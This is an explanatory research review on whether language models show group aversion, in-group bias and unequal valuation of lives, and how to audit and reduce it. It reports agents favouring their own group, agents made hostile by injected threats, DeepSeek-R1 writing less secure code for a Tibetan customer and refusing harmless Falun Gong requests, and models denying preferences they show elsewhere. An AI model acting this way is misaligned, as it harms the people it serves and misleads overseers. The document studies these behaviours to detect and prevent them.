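The neutral story is the better comparison because any extra text may affect a model. An unpleasant story raised the probability of "wrong" by 24 to 53 percentage points compared with the neutral story. These changes are far larger than any that a meta-analysis has found in people.

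However, the models may have treated the story as relevant. In the instructions, the story came just before the sentence "Later, you are asked to evaluate the following scenario." A model might have partly judged the story itself, especially Gemma, which called almost everything wrong. The unpleasant stories also covered several kinds of bad experience, and Shaw and colleagues did not analyze the disgusting ones separately.

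In another experiment, the models chose what they would do in situations with a clear right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama-3.2-3B gave the right action a probability of 96% with no story, 75% after a neutral one and 66% after an unpleasant one, so a neutral story was enough to produce most of the drop. GPT-4.1 stayed above 98% throughout. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

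### Where the model studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that negative emotion can make models judge behavior more harshly. Tak and colleagues and Shaw and colleagues both found this in Qwen3-4B, using different methods. But only Tak and colleagues isolated the effect of disgust on the judge:

| Study | Source of the emotion | Is disgust separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Instructions or steering | Yes |
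| Saim and Jiang | The narrator's stated feeling | Yes, but it belongs to the narrator |
| Shaw and colleagues | An unrelated story or picture | No |

The studies disagree about whether a model in a negative emotional state still distinguishes between better and worse acts. In Tak and colleagues' experiment, the model still condemned more harmful acts more strongly. By contrast, Gemma gave nearly every situation the same verdict after an unpleasant story. Saim and Jiang found an intermediate effect when they compared reasonable claims, such as expecting dinner from a boyfriend on an anniversary, with unreasonable ones, such as expecting it because his brother has died. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B reverse its ranking of the two kinds of claim in 20% of cases, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1. Differences in the strength of the emotion and the ability of the model may explain much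 of this disagreement.

The two studies' results also differ on posts from the same Reddit forum. Saim and Jiang found that negative emotions usually lowered ratings of one-sentence descriptions, while Shaw and colleagues found that ratings of full posts didn't shift in a consistent direction. A long post gives a model more information about the conflict, so an emotional phrase or an unrelated story may matter less. If so, an aversion to a group might affect a quick decision about a name more than a decision about a detailed case file.

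### From disgusting habits to immoral people

A harsher judgment of an act doesn't necessarily lower the standing of the person who did it. Laurent and Li ran four experiments on disgusting habits to test whether it does in people's judgments.

In Experiment 1, 275 people read about John, who snacked on either chips or dead skin from his feet in front of the television. He then either masturbated in a restroom stall or shoplifted. Participants rated John as more immoral when he ate the skin (4.59 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale), but they did not rate the masturbation or shoplifting as significantly worse or want to punish him more.

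In Experiment 2, 238 students compared a man with disgusting habits, such as enjoying the smell of feces, with one whose habits were odd but not disgusting. When each man bought dinner for a penniless stranger, participants rated the one with disgusting habits as less moral (5.81 against 6.22). They did not give him significantly less praise, although Laurent and Li describe people who seem disgusting as "less praiseworthy". Praise was lower only as an indirect effect in a mediation analysis, through his lower moral character ratings.

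In Experiment 3, 302 participants judged an eight-year-old boy who had misbehaved at school. They thought he was less kind, obedient and intelligent if he ate boogers than if he loved vegetables and disliked sweets. They gave him almost the same punishment in both cases, 5.71 and 5.68 minutes of time-out. The comparison was not quite fair, because adults may see a child who loves vegetables as unusually obedient.

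In Experiment 4, John had done nothing wrong, but the 290 participants rated him as more immoral if he had disgusting habits (3.66 against 2.74). They also thought he was more likely to do bad things and said they would be less surprised if he did. Laurent and Li suggest that this explains the punishment results. People may think worse of the man but also find his bad behavior less shocking, and the two effects may cancel out. The evidence for this is weak, because surprise correlated at only 0.12 with how immoral the behavior seemed.

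These experiments support a link between disgusting habits and a lower opinion of someone's character, but not worse treatment. They also don't show moral exclusion, because a person who calls John immoral is still holding him to moral rules and may believe those rules protect him as much as anyone else. John's habits are also his alone, so the results don't show that people would think less of everyone in a group.

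### A test for models

None of the three model studies tests this step from judging acts to judging people. Tak and colleagues came closest with a task that described an accusation with balanced evidence and added a cue about the accused, such as that a student accused of cheating was on probation for missing deadlines. Anger and sadness did not reliably change how much Qwen3-4B relied on such cues, but the researchers did not test disgust.

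A direct test could start with 200 new pairs of descriptions. Each pair would describe the same person with either a disgusting habit or an equally odd but clean one. The model would rate the person's character, then say how much compensation they should receive for a broken arm. The compensation question measures how much the person's interests count, which a rating of character does not. If the difference in character ratings varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for the average would be:

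1.96 × 1.5 / √200 ≈ 0.2 points

That is small enough to detect gaps like the ones Laurent and Li found in adults' characters, which ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 points.

The researchers would then subtract the disgust vector while the model read the descriptions. If disgust caused the gap, the ratings of people with disgusting habits should rise toward the other people's ratings. If the gap stayed the same, the model might instead be inferring that someone with such habits ignores social rules. Repeating the test with anger, fear and random vectors would show whether any change was specific to disgust.

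The researchers could extend the test to groups by inventing two villages. The prompt would describe disgusting habits in one and odd but clean habits in the other, then ask the model to set compensation for a resident of each, with no other information about either person. The experiment would support the first two links if the model gave less to the resident of the first village and subtracting the disgust vector at that village's name removed the difference. Asking the model to write each resident's insurance claim would test the third link.

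## Language-model agents that favor their own group without a learned aversion

In the proposed experiment with two invented villages, a model told that it lives in one village might give the other less compensation simply because it favors its own side, without any aversion to the other. Such a boundary bias depends only on who counts as "us" and who as "them", so it can arise without stereotypes, disgust or any history between the groups.

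### Tajfel's minimal-group experiment

The psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in 1970 that an arbitrary group label can produce this bias in people. In one experiment, schoolboys in Bristol, England, estimated how many dots had appeared on a screen. The experimenters told some boys that they were overestimators and others that they were underestimators, but had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff tables, picking one column in each table to set how much money two other boys would receive. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he never gave money to himself.

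These four columns come from a table of this kind in a later experiment with language models:

| Recipient | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Member of other group | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Column 7 gives both recipients 12 points. Choosing column 1 moves six points from the other group's member to the member of the chooser's own group, and the total stays at 24. Tajfel's boys usually split the money about evenly when both recipients belonged to the same group, but most gave more to their own group's member when the recipients came from different groups.

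A choice of 18 and 6 doesn't show whether the chooser wants more for his own group or less for the other. Tajfel separated these motives with tables in which both payoffs rose together. Suppose the options run from 7 for the boy's own group and 1 for the other, up to 19 and 25. A boy who wants the most for his group will choose 19 and 25, while one who chooses 7 and 1 gives up 12 points to put his group ahead. Tajfel found that being ahead mattered more to the boys than getting the most for their group. They can hardly have felt disgust at a code number, so people may harm outsiders just to come out ahead of them.

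### The same experiment with 64 agents

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment with 64 agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents played students at the same school, and each kept a memory of earlier rounds. In one condition, the researchers randomly divided the agents into two equal groups. In the other, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human.

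The agents chose from 13 columns, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the first recipient. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group. There were three kinds of table, which differed in how much the second recipient lost for each point the first gained. The results below are average column numbers, where 7 is neutral.

| Loss per point gained | Other group is agents: one recipient from each group | Other group is agents: both from own group | Other group is human: one recipient from each group | Other group is human: both from own group |
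|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

When all the students were agents, they clearly favored their own group. In the second row, their average choice was near column 4, which gives about 15 points to their own side and 9 to the other. The shifts are large, about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, if the published standard errors describe variation among the 64 agents. The agents favored their own side even when this lowered the total. In the first kind of table, column 5 gives 4 points to one recipient and takes 5 from the other, while column 7 leaves both at zero.

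One agent chose to give its groupmate 19 points and take 14 from the other student. It explained, "I want to support my own group member the most", and didn't criticize the other group. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but nothing in the setup could have taught the agents to dislike "Group B", a label the researchers assigned at random.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as both favoritism toward one group and derogation of the other. Their tables can't separate the two because nearly every gain for one side is a loss for the other, and they did not use Tajfel's tables in which both payoffs rise together. The prompt also told each agent that its own outcome depended on how others allocated points to it, so an agent might favor its groupmates because it expects them to favor it in return. GPT-4o-mini may also have been reproducing Tajfel's famous result from its training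 text.

The bias disappeared when the agents believed that the other group was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned group bias from human writing and, separately, a norm of treating humans fairly. To test this, they deliberately undermined the agents' belief that the other group was human, and the bias returned. In the table with equal gains and losses, the average column fell to between 2.88 and 6.38 across versions of the test. The lowest average corresponds to about 16 points for the agents' own group and 8 for the other. Because the researchers encouraged the doubt, the result doesn't show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

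The agents treated the other students fairly only while they believed them to be human. When they mistook a student for a computer program, they may have thought that nobody would lose anything. That would differ from moral exclusion, though it may look similar, because someone who dehumanizes a homeless man knows that he is a person.

### Predicting weaker emotion in other groups

Real groups come with stereotypes and histories, which can add to a boundary bias or hide it. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, told models to take on an identity, such as "a white person" or "a person from Japan". Each model then read a sentence in which someone described an emotional event, such as feeling sad about job rejections, and rated the strength of the emotion from 0 to 100. The study used 6,050 events and varied the race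 or ethnicity, nationality or religion of both the assigned identity and the writer.

They took the average rating for same-group pairs, subtracted the average for different-group pairs, and divided the result by the standard deviation of all pairs' average ratings.

| Model | Average gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.11 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.13 |

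For nationality, with the simplest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 2.40 standard deviations, and one standard deviation was 12.25 points. The difference in points was therefore:

2.40 × 12.25 ≈ 29

This is a very large difference on a 100-point scale. However, the figures for different models are hard to compare, because when a model's ratings barely vary, a gap of only a few points can be large in standard deviations.

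These ratings may reflect role-play more than the model's own responses. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to follow its assigned identity strictly, its nationality gap grew from 2.40 to as much as 3.78. The model may have been predicting that people care less about foreigners, which is often true. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes predicted stronger emotion in people of other religions than in people of its assigned religion.

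Llama-3.1-8B also treated some outsiders differently from others, which a pure boundary bias would not do. Its lowest nationality rating was for a Palestinian reader paired with an Israeli writer, and its ratings were also low for a Ukrainian reader paired with a Russian writer. Its ratings seem to combine a general preference for the same group with information about particular conflicts. Hou and colleagues averaged over twelve emotions, including joy and fear, so their results don't show infrahumanization, which concerns only uniquely human emotions.

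### Threats in a simulated town

Favoring one's own group is different from attacking another. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 25 agents to find out what makes groups hostile to each other. They divided the agents into two arbitrary groups and let them plan their days, move around and talk for three simulated days.

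The researchers repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory. Some said that the other group threatened the agent's safety or resources (a realistic threat), and others that it threatened the agent's values and traditions (a symbolic threat). The researchers ran four conditions ten times each, with neither threat, one of the two, or both.

Realistic threat increased the rate of hostile acts more than symbolic threat did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16. These are on a logarithmic scale. If the analysis coded each threat as 0 when absent and 1 when present, realistic threat alone multiplied the rate by *e*^0.33 ≈ 1.39, and symbolic threat alone multiplied it by *e*^0.16 ≈ 1.17. The two threats together had an additional coefficient of −0.15, so their combined effect was:

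*e*^(0.33 + 0.16 − 0.15) ≈ 1.40

Adding a symbolic threat to a realistic one made almost no difference. Symbolic threat increased hostility almost entirely by making agents favor their own group more, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. Agents committed fewer hostile acts in the hour after friendly or neutral contact between the groups.

Without threats, the agents mostly remained neutral or cooperative. This suggests a group boundary alone does not lead to open hostility, although the agents in that condition also received statements denying any threat. The threat conditions are a limited guide to what a model would do unprompted, because statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" come close to telling an agent how to behave. The researchers also chose a Mistral model because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it.

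Abdurahman and colleagues also found a direction for hostility in the model's internal activity by comparing hostile and peaceful responses to members of another group. Steering the model toward this direction raised the average hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Realistic threat caused more hostile acts in the town, but statements about symbolic threat activated the direction more strongly than statements about realistic threat did. Researchers therefore can't assume that the group whose name most strongly activates a negative direction will receive the worst treatment.

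### Exchange rates between lives

All of these experiments assigned the model to a group. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did not assign models to a group and asked them to compare outcomes for other people. Their method comes closest to directly measuring moral standing in a model, because it estimates how much weight the model gives to people's lives.

Each prompt described two states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number that is higher when the model chooses the outcome more often. They treated utilities as varying randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

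Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve for the utility of saving *N* lives:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that a model values as much as one life from another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

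An exchange rate of 10 to 1 can come from either a strong or a weak preference. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. When *a* is 1 and Δ*b* is 2.3, the rate is *e*^2.3 ≈ 10, and the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time if each utility has a variance of 1. When *a* is 0.2 and Δ*b* is 0.46, the rate is still about 10, but with the same variance the model chooses the Japanese life only 63% of the time. A slight preference can therefore produce a high exchange rate when the model hardly responds to the number of lives.

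### What a forced choice measures

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the unequal weights came from forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o compared lives from the same countries on two rating scales. On the four-point scale, the model had to favor one country, and its ratings were unequal. The five-point scale added a "No preference" option, which the model chose for every pair of countries.

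This is strong evidence that the answers depend on the format, but it does not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. It may choose "No preference" for the same reason it denies bias when asked. But a preference that appears only when the model must break a tie may never affect a real decision. Researchers could test this by keeping the neutral option and changing the numbers. If a model prefers saving two Americans to saving one Japanese person, its real exchange rate is far from 10 to 1.

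Mazeika and colleagues defend forced choices by stressing how consistent the answers are. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. But consistency alone does not show that a model cares about the outcomes, since a model that always chose the country that comes first in the alphabet would also be perfectly consistent. Open questions, such as which of a museum's paintings the model would save from a fire, provide better evidence. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict some answers outside the forced choices, although choosing a painting is very different from choosing a patient.

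The question is also ambiguous. It asks which state of the world the model would prefer, not which group it would save if it could save only one. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more surprising one, or the one that suggests medicine is improving where people most need it.

### Newer models and other measures

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to see whether such weights change with the task. The models compared 50 outcomes, including preventing deaths in seven world regions, and could reason before answering. They made these comparisons with no other task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

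The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but their relative weights changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of their utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, or 3.68 times for Claude. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions, compared with two regions in the video script and none in the other three contexts.

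Some models ranked lives more consistently across contexts than others. For outcomes involving human life, the correlation between two contexts fell as low as 0.42 for a Qwen model but never below 0.96 for Claude. A researcher who finds that a model values a group less should therefore repeat the test in several kinds of task before treating the result as a lasting feature of the model.

Arctotherium (2025), writing for the news site Pirate Wires, applied the exchange-rate method to newer models and other groups. Most of the models consistently chose to save queer and trans people from terminal illness before straight and cisgender people. This test has the same weaknesses as the original because it uses the same method, but the direction of the result is still informative. Hostile writing about gay people often describes them as disgusting, so a model that had learned this disgust should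 have ranked them lower. Post-training against prejudice could have overcorrected.

The nationality results don't fit a simple boundary bias either. If GPT-4o treated its developer's country as its own group, it should have ranked American lives high, but it didn't. The results also don't show that the word "American" triggers a negative response in the model. A model could give groups unequal weight for other reasons, such as associating some countries with greater need.

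Asking a model for amounts of money avoids forcing it to choose between groups, but the amounts can reflect economic differences as well as moral standing. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models set different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, and some of this variation is reasonable because wages and living costs differ. To use compensation as a measure of moral standing, researchers should compare groups within one country and describe everyone as having the same income and the same loss.

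### Separating the three explanations in one model

These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show which explanation applies to any one model. A single experiment could, if researchers had a model divide points, medicine or compensation between two groups and changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Boundary bias | Unequal valuation without aversion | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
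| Tell the model that it belongs to the disfavored group | Gap reverses | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Give the model no group | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Subtract the negative response at the group's name | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

More than one explanation may apply to the same model, but simple arithmetic can separate their effects. Suppose that a model gives group X an average of 10 points less than group Y when the prompt says it belongs to Y, and 2 points more when the prompt says it belongs to X. If the boundary bias is equally strong in both directions, the part of the gap that does not depend on membership is:

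(10 − 2) / 2 = 4 points

The part due to the boundary is:

(10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points

With no assigned group, the model should then give X about 4 points less than Y. A very different result would mean that the two parts are not additive.

To find out how much of the 4 points comes from an aversion, the researchers would subtract the "disgusted" vector, or another negative emotion vector, when the model reads X's name. If the gap fell from 4 points to 1, about 3 points would depend on the aversion, and the remaining point would be unequal valuation without it. The boundary part should stay near 6. If it also shrank, the steering might just have made the model less responsive to the groups' names.

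The researchers should repeat the experiment with tasks that serve only one group, because an aversion might also cause careless work, which dividing points between groups would not test. For DeepSeek-R1, which wrote less secure code for a customer in Tibet, they could add a line to the prompt saying that the model works for a Tibetan organization. If the code became as secure as it is for other customers, a boundary bias would be the better explanation. If the flaws remained, the researchers would need to examine the model's internals to tell whether the cause was an aversion or a lower valuation of the customer.

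## Detecting and preventing aversion to groups during training

Developers who want to keep a model from learning an aversion to groups may still want it to have other aversions, such as an aversion to cruelty, which might make it refuse more reliably to help with cruel acts. But training text often describes cruel acts and the people involved in the same sentence, so a model could learn to respond negatively to both. Human disgust poses a similar problem. Philosophers and legal scholars have long debated whether it is worth having as a moral emotion when it is so often directed at the wrong target.

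### The case against disgust

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2004) argues that disgust is never a good reason to make a practice illegal. On this account, people are uncomfortable about having animal bodies and project that discomfort onto vulnerable groups, whom they imagine as dirty or contaminating. In the Open University podcast *Multiculturalism Bites*, Nussbaum gives the example of her father, a lawyer from the American South, who believed that nobody could use a glass again after a Black person had drunk from it.

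Nussbaum's main opponent is Lord Devlin, a British judge who argued in 1959 that a society may ban conduct that disgusts a reasonable person, even if it harms nobody. Nussbaum replies that disgust is a poor guide to danger. Interracial marriage disgusted many people although it endangered no one, and people often admire greed and sharp business practices, which do real damage.

Nussbaum accepts emotions other than disgust in law, such as indignation, which responds to a wrongful harm and can be supported with reasons that other citizens can share. Giner-Sorolla and Russell found experimentally that anger also predicts likening a group to animals, which makes the contrast with disgust less sharp. But an angry person usually claims that someone has done harm, which others can check, while someone who finds a group disgusting may make no such claim.

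### Two defenses of disgust

In *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, Clark and Fessler (2015) object that critics look mainly at disgust that supports norms the critics reject. People also feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal and racism. Supporters of American laws against interracial marriage once appealed to purity, and people today feel disgust at those laws.

Clark and Fessler also propose that disgust is a low-risk way to enforce norms. A bystander who shows disgust and moves away is less likely to get hurt than one who angrily confronts a bully, but still signals disapproval. Other bystanders then learn that they are not alone in objecting, and the bully learns that a large group might unite against them. On this view, mistreating the target breaks a separate norm about treating wrongdoers humanely and is not an inevitable result of disgust.

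In their defense of disgust, they concede that it is tied more closely than anger to judgments of someone's character or identity, and that it responds less to intentions and excuses. They consider this useful when a person keeps offending and apologizing. It is much harder to defend when the target is a group, because most members have done nothing to reveal a bad character.

In Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth thinks disgust at cruelty and cheating is valuable, but doubts that people can unlearn disgust at the wrong things. Medical students who dissect corpses become less disgusted at touching cold bodies, but remain just as disgusted at touching the warm bodies of people who have recently died. Exposure may therefore have only narrow effects.

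Kurth would instead train attention and self-control with if-then plans. A person who feels disgust at members of a minority could resolve, "If I see them, I'll relax and be friendly." Several studies have found that such plans reduce disgust at things like bodily fluids, but no one had tested the plans on disgust toward a group when Kurth wrote the article.

### What developers should aim for

These defenses of disgust give developers little reason to build something like it into a model. Clark and Fessler value disgust because it lets people object without risking a fight. A model that declines to help a bully doesn't face that risk and can explain what is wrong with the request. Refusal also doesn't seem to require hostility. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training made Claude much less willing to help a fugitive but did not make its "hostile" vector more active.

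Kurth's advice also rests on the fact that people can't edit their own disgust, so controlling it is often the best they can do. This limit may not apply to models, because developers can change a model's parameters and may be able to remove the association itself. Removal is better where it works, because a model that has only learned to control its output may still act on the association in situations its training did not cover.

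A reasonable aim is for a model to show aversion to cruel acts but not to the people named beside them. This is difficult because reports of a massacre name the victims' group as often as they describe the killing. A model could learn to associate the name with horror even if every report was sympathetic to the victims.

To separate the two responses, researchers could vary the act and the group independently. Suppose that they measured the activity of a negative emotion vector and got these invented results:

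| Group named | Cruel act | Harmless act |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 9 | 4 |
| Comparison group | 8 | 1 |

The large difference between cruel and harmless acts may be desirable, but the 3-point difference between the groups in the last column is a problem because nothing bad has happened. The groups differ by only 1 point for cruel acts, perhaps because cruelty already produces nearly the strongest response the model can give. An audit that used only upsetting scenarios could therefore miss most of an aversion, so most audit tasks should be ordinary.

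### Designing an audit

An audit based on matched pairs would give the model identical tasks for different groups and measure three outcomes:

- **Work quality:** The model writes code, grades essays and drafts letters. The auditors remove the group's name before anyone judges the work, and test code by attacking it.
- **Refusals:** The model receives only harmless requests, so any refusal is a mistake.
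- **Allocation:** The model divides medicine or compensation between people with the same needs and income, and it may choose an equal split.

Auditors should report the three outcomes separately and compare quality only on tasks the model completed for both groups, so that refusals do not distort the comparison.

Auditors need to compare groups that are about equally rare in the training text. They could also include a fictional group to test how the model responds to a name that was not in that text.

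Auditors should also test the model at several stages of training. A gap that exists after text prediction suggests that the training text caused it, while one that appears only during reinforcement learning suggests that the scoring did. The model does not reliably follow requests at the earliest stage, so auditors could instead give it the first lines of a program, including a comment that names the client, and let it continue. They would need to use the same format at later stages to compare the results.

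### How many responses an audit needs

Small audits can easily miss real gaps. CrowdStrike's highest reported rate of vulnerable code was 27.2%, for a customer in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt named no customer. An auditor who expects a gap of this size and wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level can calculate the number of independent responses needed for each group:

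(1.96 × √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769) + 0.842 × √(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728))² / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 414

In this formula, 1.96 sets the significance level, 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection, and 0.231 is the average of the two rates. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each prompt. Even if these were all independent, an audit of that size would detect such a gap only about 59% of the time.

If the auditor runs every task five times and the results from runs of the same task correlate at 0.5, the required number of responses triples to about 1,240 for each group, or 248 tasks run five times each.

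These figures treat the two groups' tasks as unrelated samples. Matched pairs need fewer responses because much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out. If results for the two groups on the same task correlate at 0.5, about 210 responses for each group are enough. An auditor rarely knows this correlation in advance, and the name may affect some tasks more than others, so planning for the larger numbers is safer.

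| Design | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|
| Different tasks, one response each | 414 |
| Different tasks, five responses each | About 1,240 |
| Same tasks for both groups | About 210 |
| Different tasks, one response each, 20 groups compared with a baseline | About 790 |

The last row adjusts for the number of comparisons. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, even if the model treats every group equally. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it nearly doubles the required sample size.

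The other two outcomes, refusal and allocation, can need fewer responses. If a model refuses 45% of harmless requests for one group, as DeepSeek-R1 did for Falun Gong, and 2% for another, about 20 requests for each group will usually reveal the difference. In an allocation test, about 200 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of a fifth of a standard deviation. Developers could therefore run a short refusal test often during training and the full audit of work quality only at a few important stages.

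### Direct and indirect questions about groups

Asking a model for its opinion of a group takes much less work than an audit, but the answer can be misleading. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' answers to direct and indirect questions. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in cities with many migrants and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento.

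For the direct test, the researchers asked each model to rate Straattaal and standard Dutch from 0 to 100 on several scales, including one from "without migration background" to "with migration background". For the indirect test, they asked it to assign each word in a list of Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall pattern.

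| Model | Direct test: difference in points | Indirect test: score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.4 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.6 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.4 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.3 (not significant) | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.2 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | −17.5 | 0.05 |

Gemma 3 12B is the clearest case of a direct question missing an association. When asked directly, it rated the two varieties as equally linked to migrants on average, but it still tended to assign the Straattaal words to the migrant names. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, so it did not consistently deny the link, and an auditor who asked only once could have received almost any answer.

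The two tests agreed more often than they disagreed, with a correlation of 0.58 across models and instructions. The correlation was higher when the indirect test named the language varieties and groups. Among 83 Dutch participants, the correlation between the ratings and a reaction-time test of the same association was only 0.19 and not significant. The researchers suggest that both tests may bring out the same learned associations in a model, while the human tests partly measure different mental processes.

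They also warn against assuming that an indirect test reveals hidden or automatic attitudes. Forty people completed a version of the word-assignment test 160 times in all, and followed the stereotype perfectly in 100 of those. The participants had probably noticed what the words had in common and deliberately applied a rule, which a model could also do.

Neither result demonstrates aversion. Straattaal developed among migrants, so a model's link between the two may simply reflect a fact about Dutch. The researchers also asked how positive or negative each variety was, which is closer to aversion, but only in the direct test. People rated Straattaal 44 points worse than standard Dutch, while the models rated it about 10 points worse on average. However, the models' average includes runs in which the researchers told them to answer as Straattaal speakers. All seven models rated Straattaal above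 standard Dutch in those runs, so one line in a prompt can reverse a model's stated opinion.

*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that stated opinions can hide a negative association. Given the same content in African American English and in standard American English, models described the speakers of African American English more negatively and assigned them less prestigious jobs in hypothetical decisions. Some of these models nonetheless described Black people favorably when asked directly. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favorable but did not remove the bias against the dialect.

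Dialect is an imperfect substitute for a group's name, because a model may respond to informal spelling as well as to race. An audit should therefore combine direct questions, indirect associations and real tasks, and give the most weight to the tasks, since they are closest to how people will use the model.

### Reading emotion vectors at group names

Auditors could use emotion vectors to check whether a worse result comes with a negative internal response. They would record how active the vectors for disgust, contempt, anger and fear are when the model reads the group's name in each matched task, and again just before it replies.

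Auditors would then test whether the groups that activate a vector most strongly receive the worst work. With 12 groups, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, but with 30 groups about 0.36 is enough. Testing many groups on a moderate number of tasks may therefore reveal more than testing two groups exhaustively. Auditors would still need to subtract the vector to find out whether it causes the gap in quality.

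Developers might be able to use similar readings to spot a problem before a gap appears in the model's behavior. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built directions for three unwanted traits: "evil", sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. When they trained models on various data sets, how far the models' activity moved along a direction correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how strongly the trait appeared afterward. They also used the directions to find training examples likely to produce a trait, including some that an AI judge had missed.

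They did not study aversion to groups. A general trait like sycophancy can appear in almost any conversation, while aversion to a group might appear only when that group is named. Developers would have to measure the direction at each group's name, and might miss a group they had not thought to include.

### Adding counterexamples

If a model has learned to hold back when a group is named because most of its examples mentioning that group are refusals, the simplest remedy is to add helpful examples that mention the group. Suppose that 1,000 training examples mention a group and 900 of them are refusals. To reduce the share of refusals to 5%, the developer would have to add 17,000 helpful examples, for a total of 18,000.

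The training examples should also cover many kinds of task. If all 17,000 were about coding, the model could learn to help with code for the group but still refuse to translate its letters. Developers can create varied examples with counterfactual data, made by copying existing examples and changing only the group. For instance, a good answer about a Danish restaurant's website becomes an equally good one about a Uyghur restaurant's website. The model then can't use the group's name to predict how good the answer should be.

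This method has worked on narrow tasks. Dixon and colleagues reduced their toxicity filter's bias against words such as "gay" by adding harmless text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, studied systems that decide whom a pronoun refers to. On average, the systems were 21.1 points more accurate when the answer matched a stereotype, such as a male doctor, than when it did not. Adding copies of the training text with the genders swapped and using less biased word representations removed the gap without significantly reducing accuracy on standard tests.

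Both studies tested bias toward groups, but neither tested whether a remedy for one task also worked on others. Hirundo's retraining of Qwen3-Coder comes closest to testing a remedy for aversion in a modern assistant. It removed some of the differences in how secure the model's code was for different customers, but did not show which part of the training helped.

Counterfactual data can also make a model worse if developers swap groups carelessly. Replacing "Ashkenazi Jewish" with "Korean" in a question about inherited disease may produce false medical advice. Swapping groups in a history of persecution would turn victims into perpetrators. Developers therefore need to leave out examples where the group's identity affects the right answer, and recognizing them takes knowledge of the subject.

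### Teaching reasons instead of bare rules

A refusal that gives a reason may be less likely to spread to other requests from the same group. "I can't help with this" is consistent with many rules a model could learn, including one against helping the group. "I can't discuss political questions in this service, but I can help with your website" makes clear that the refusal is about the topic, not the people.

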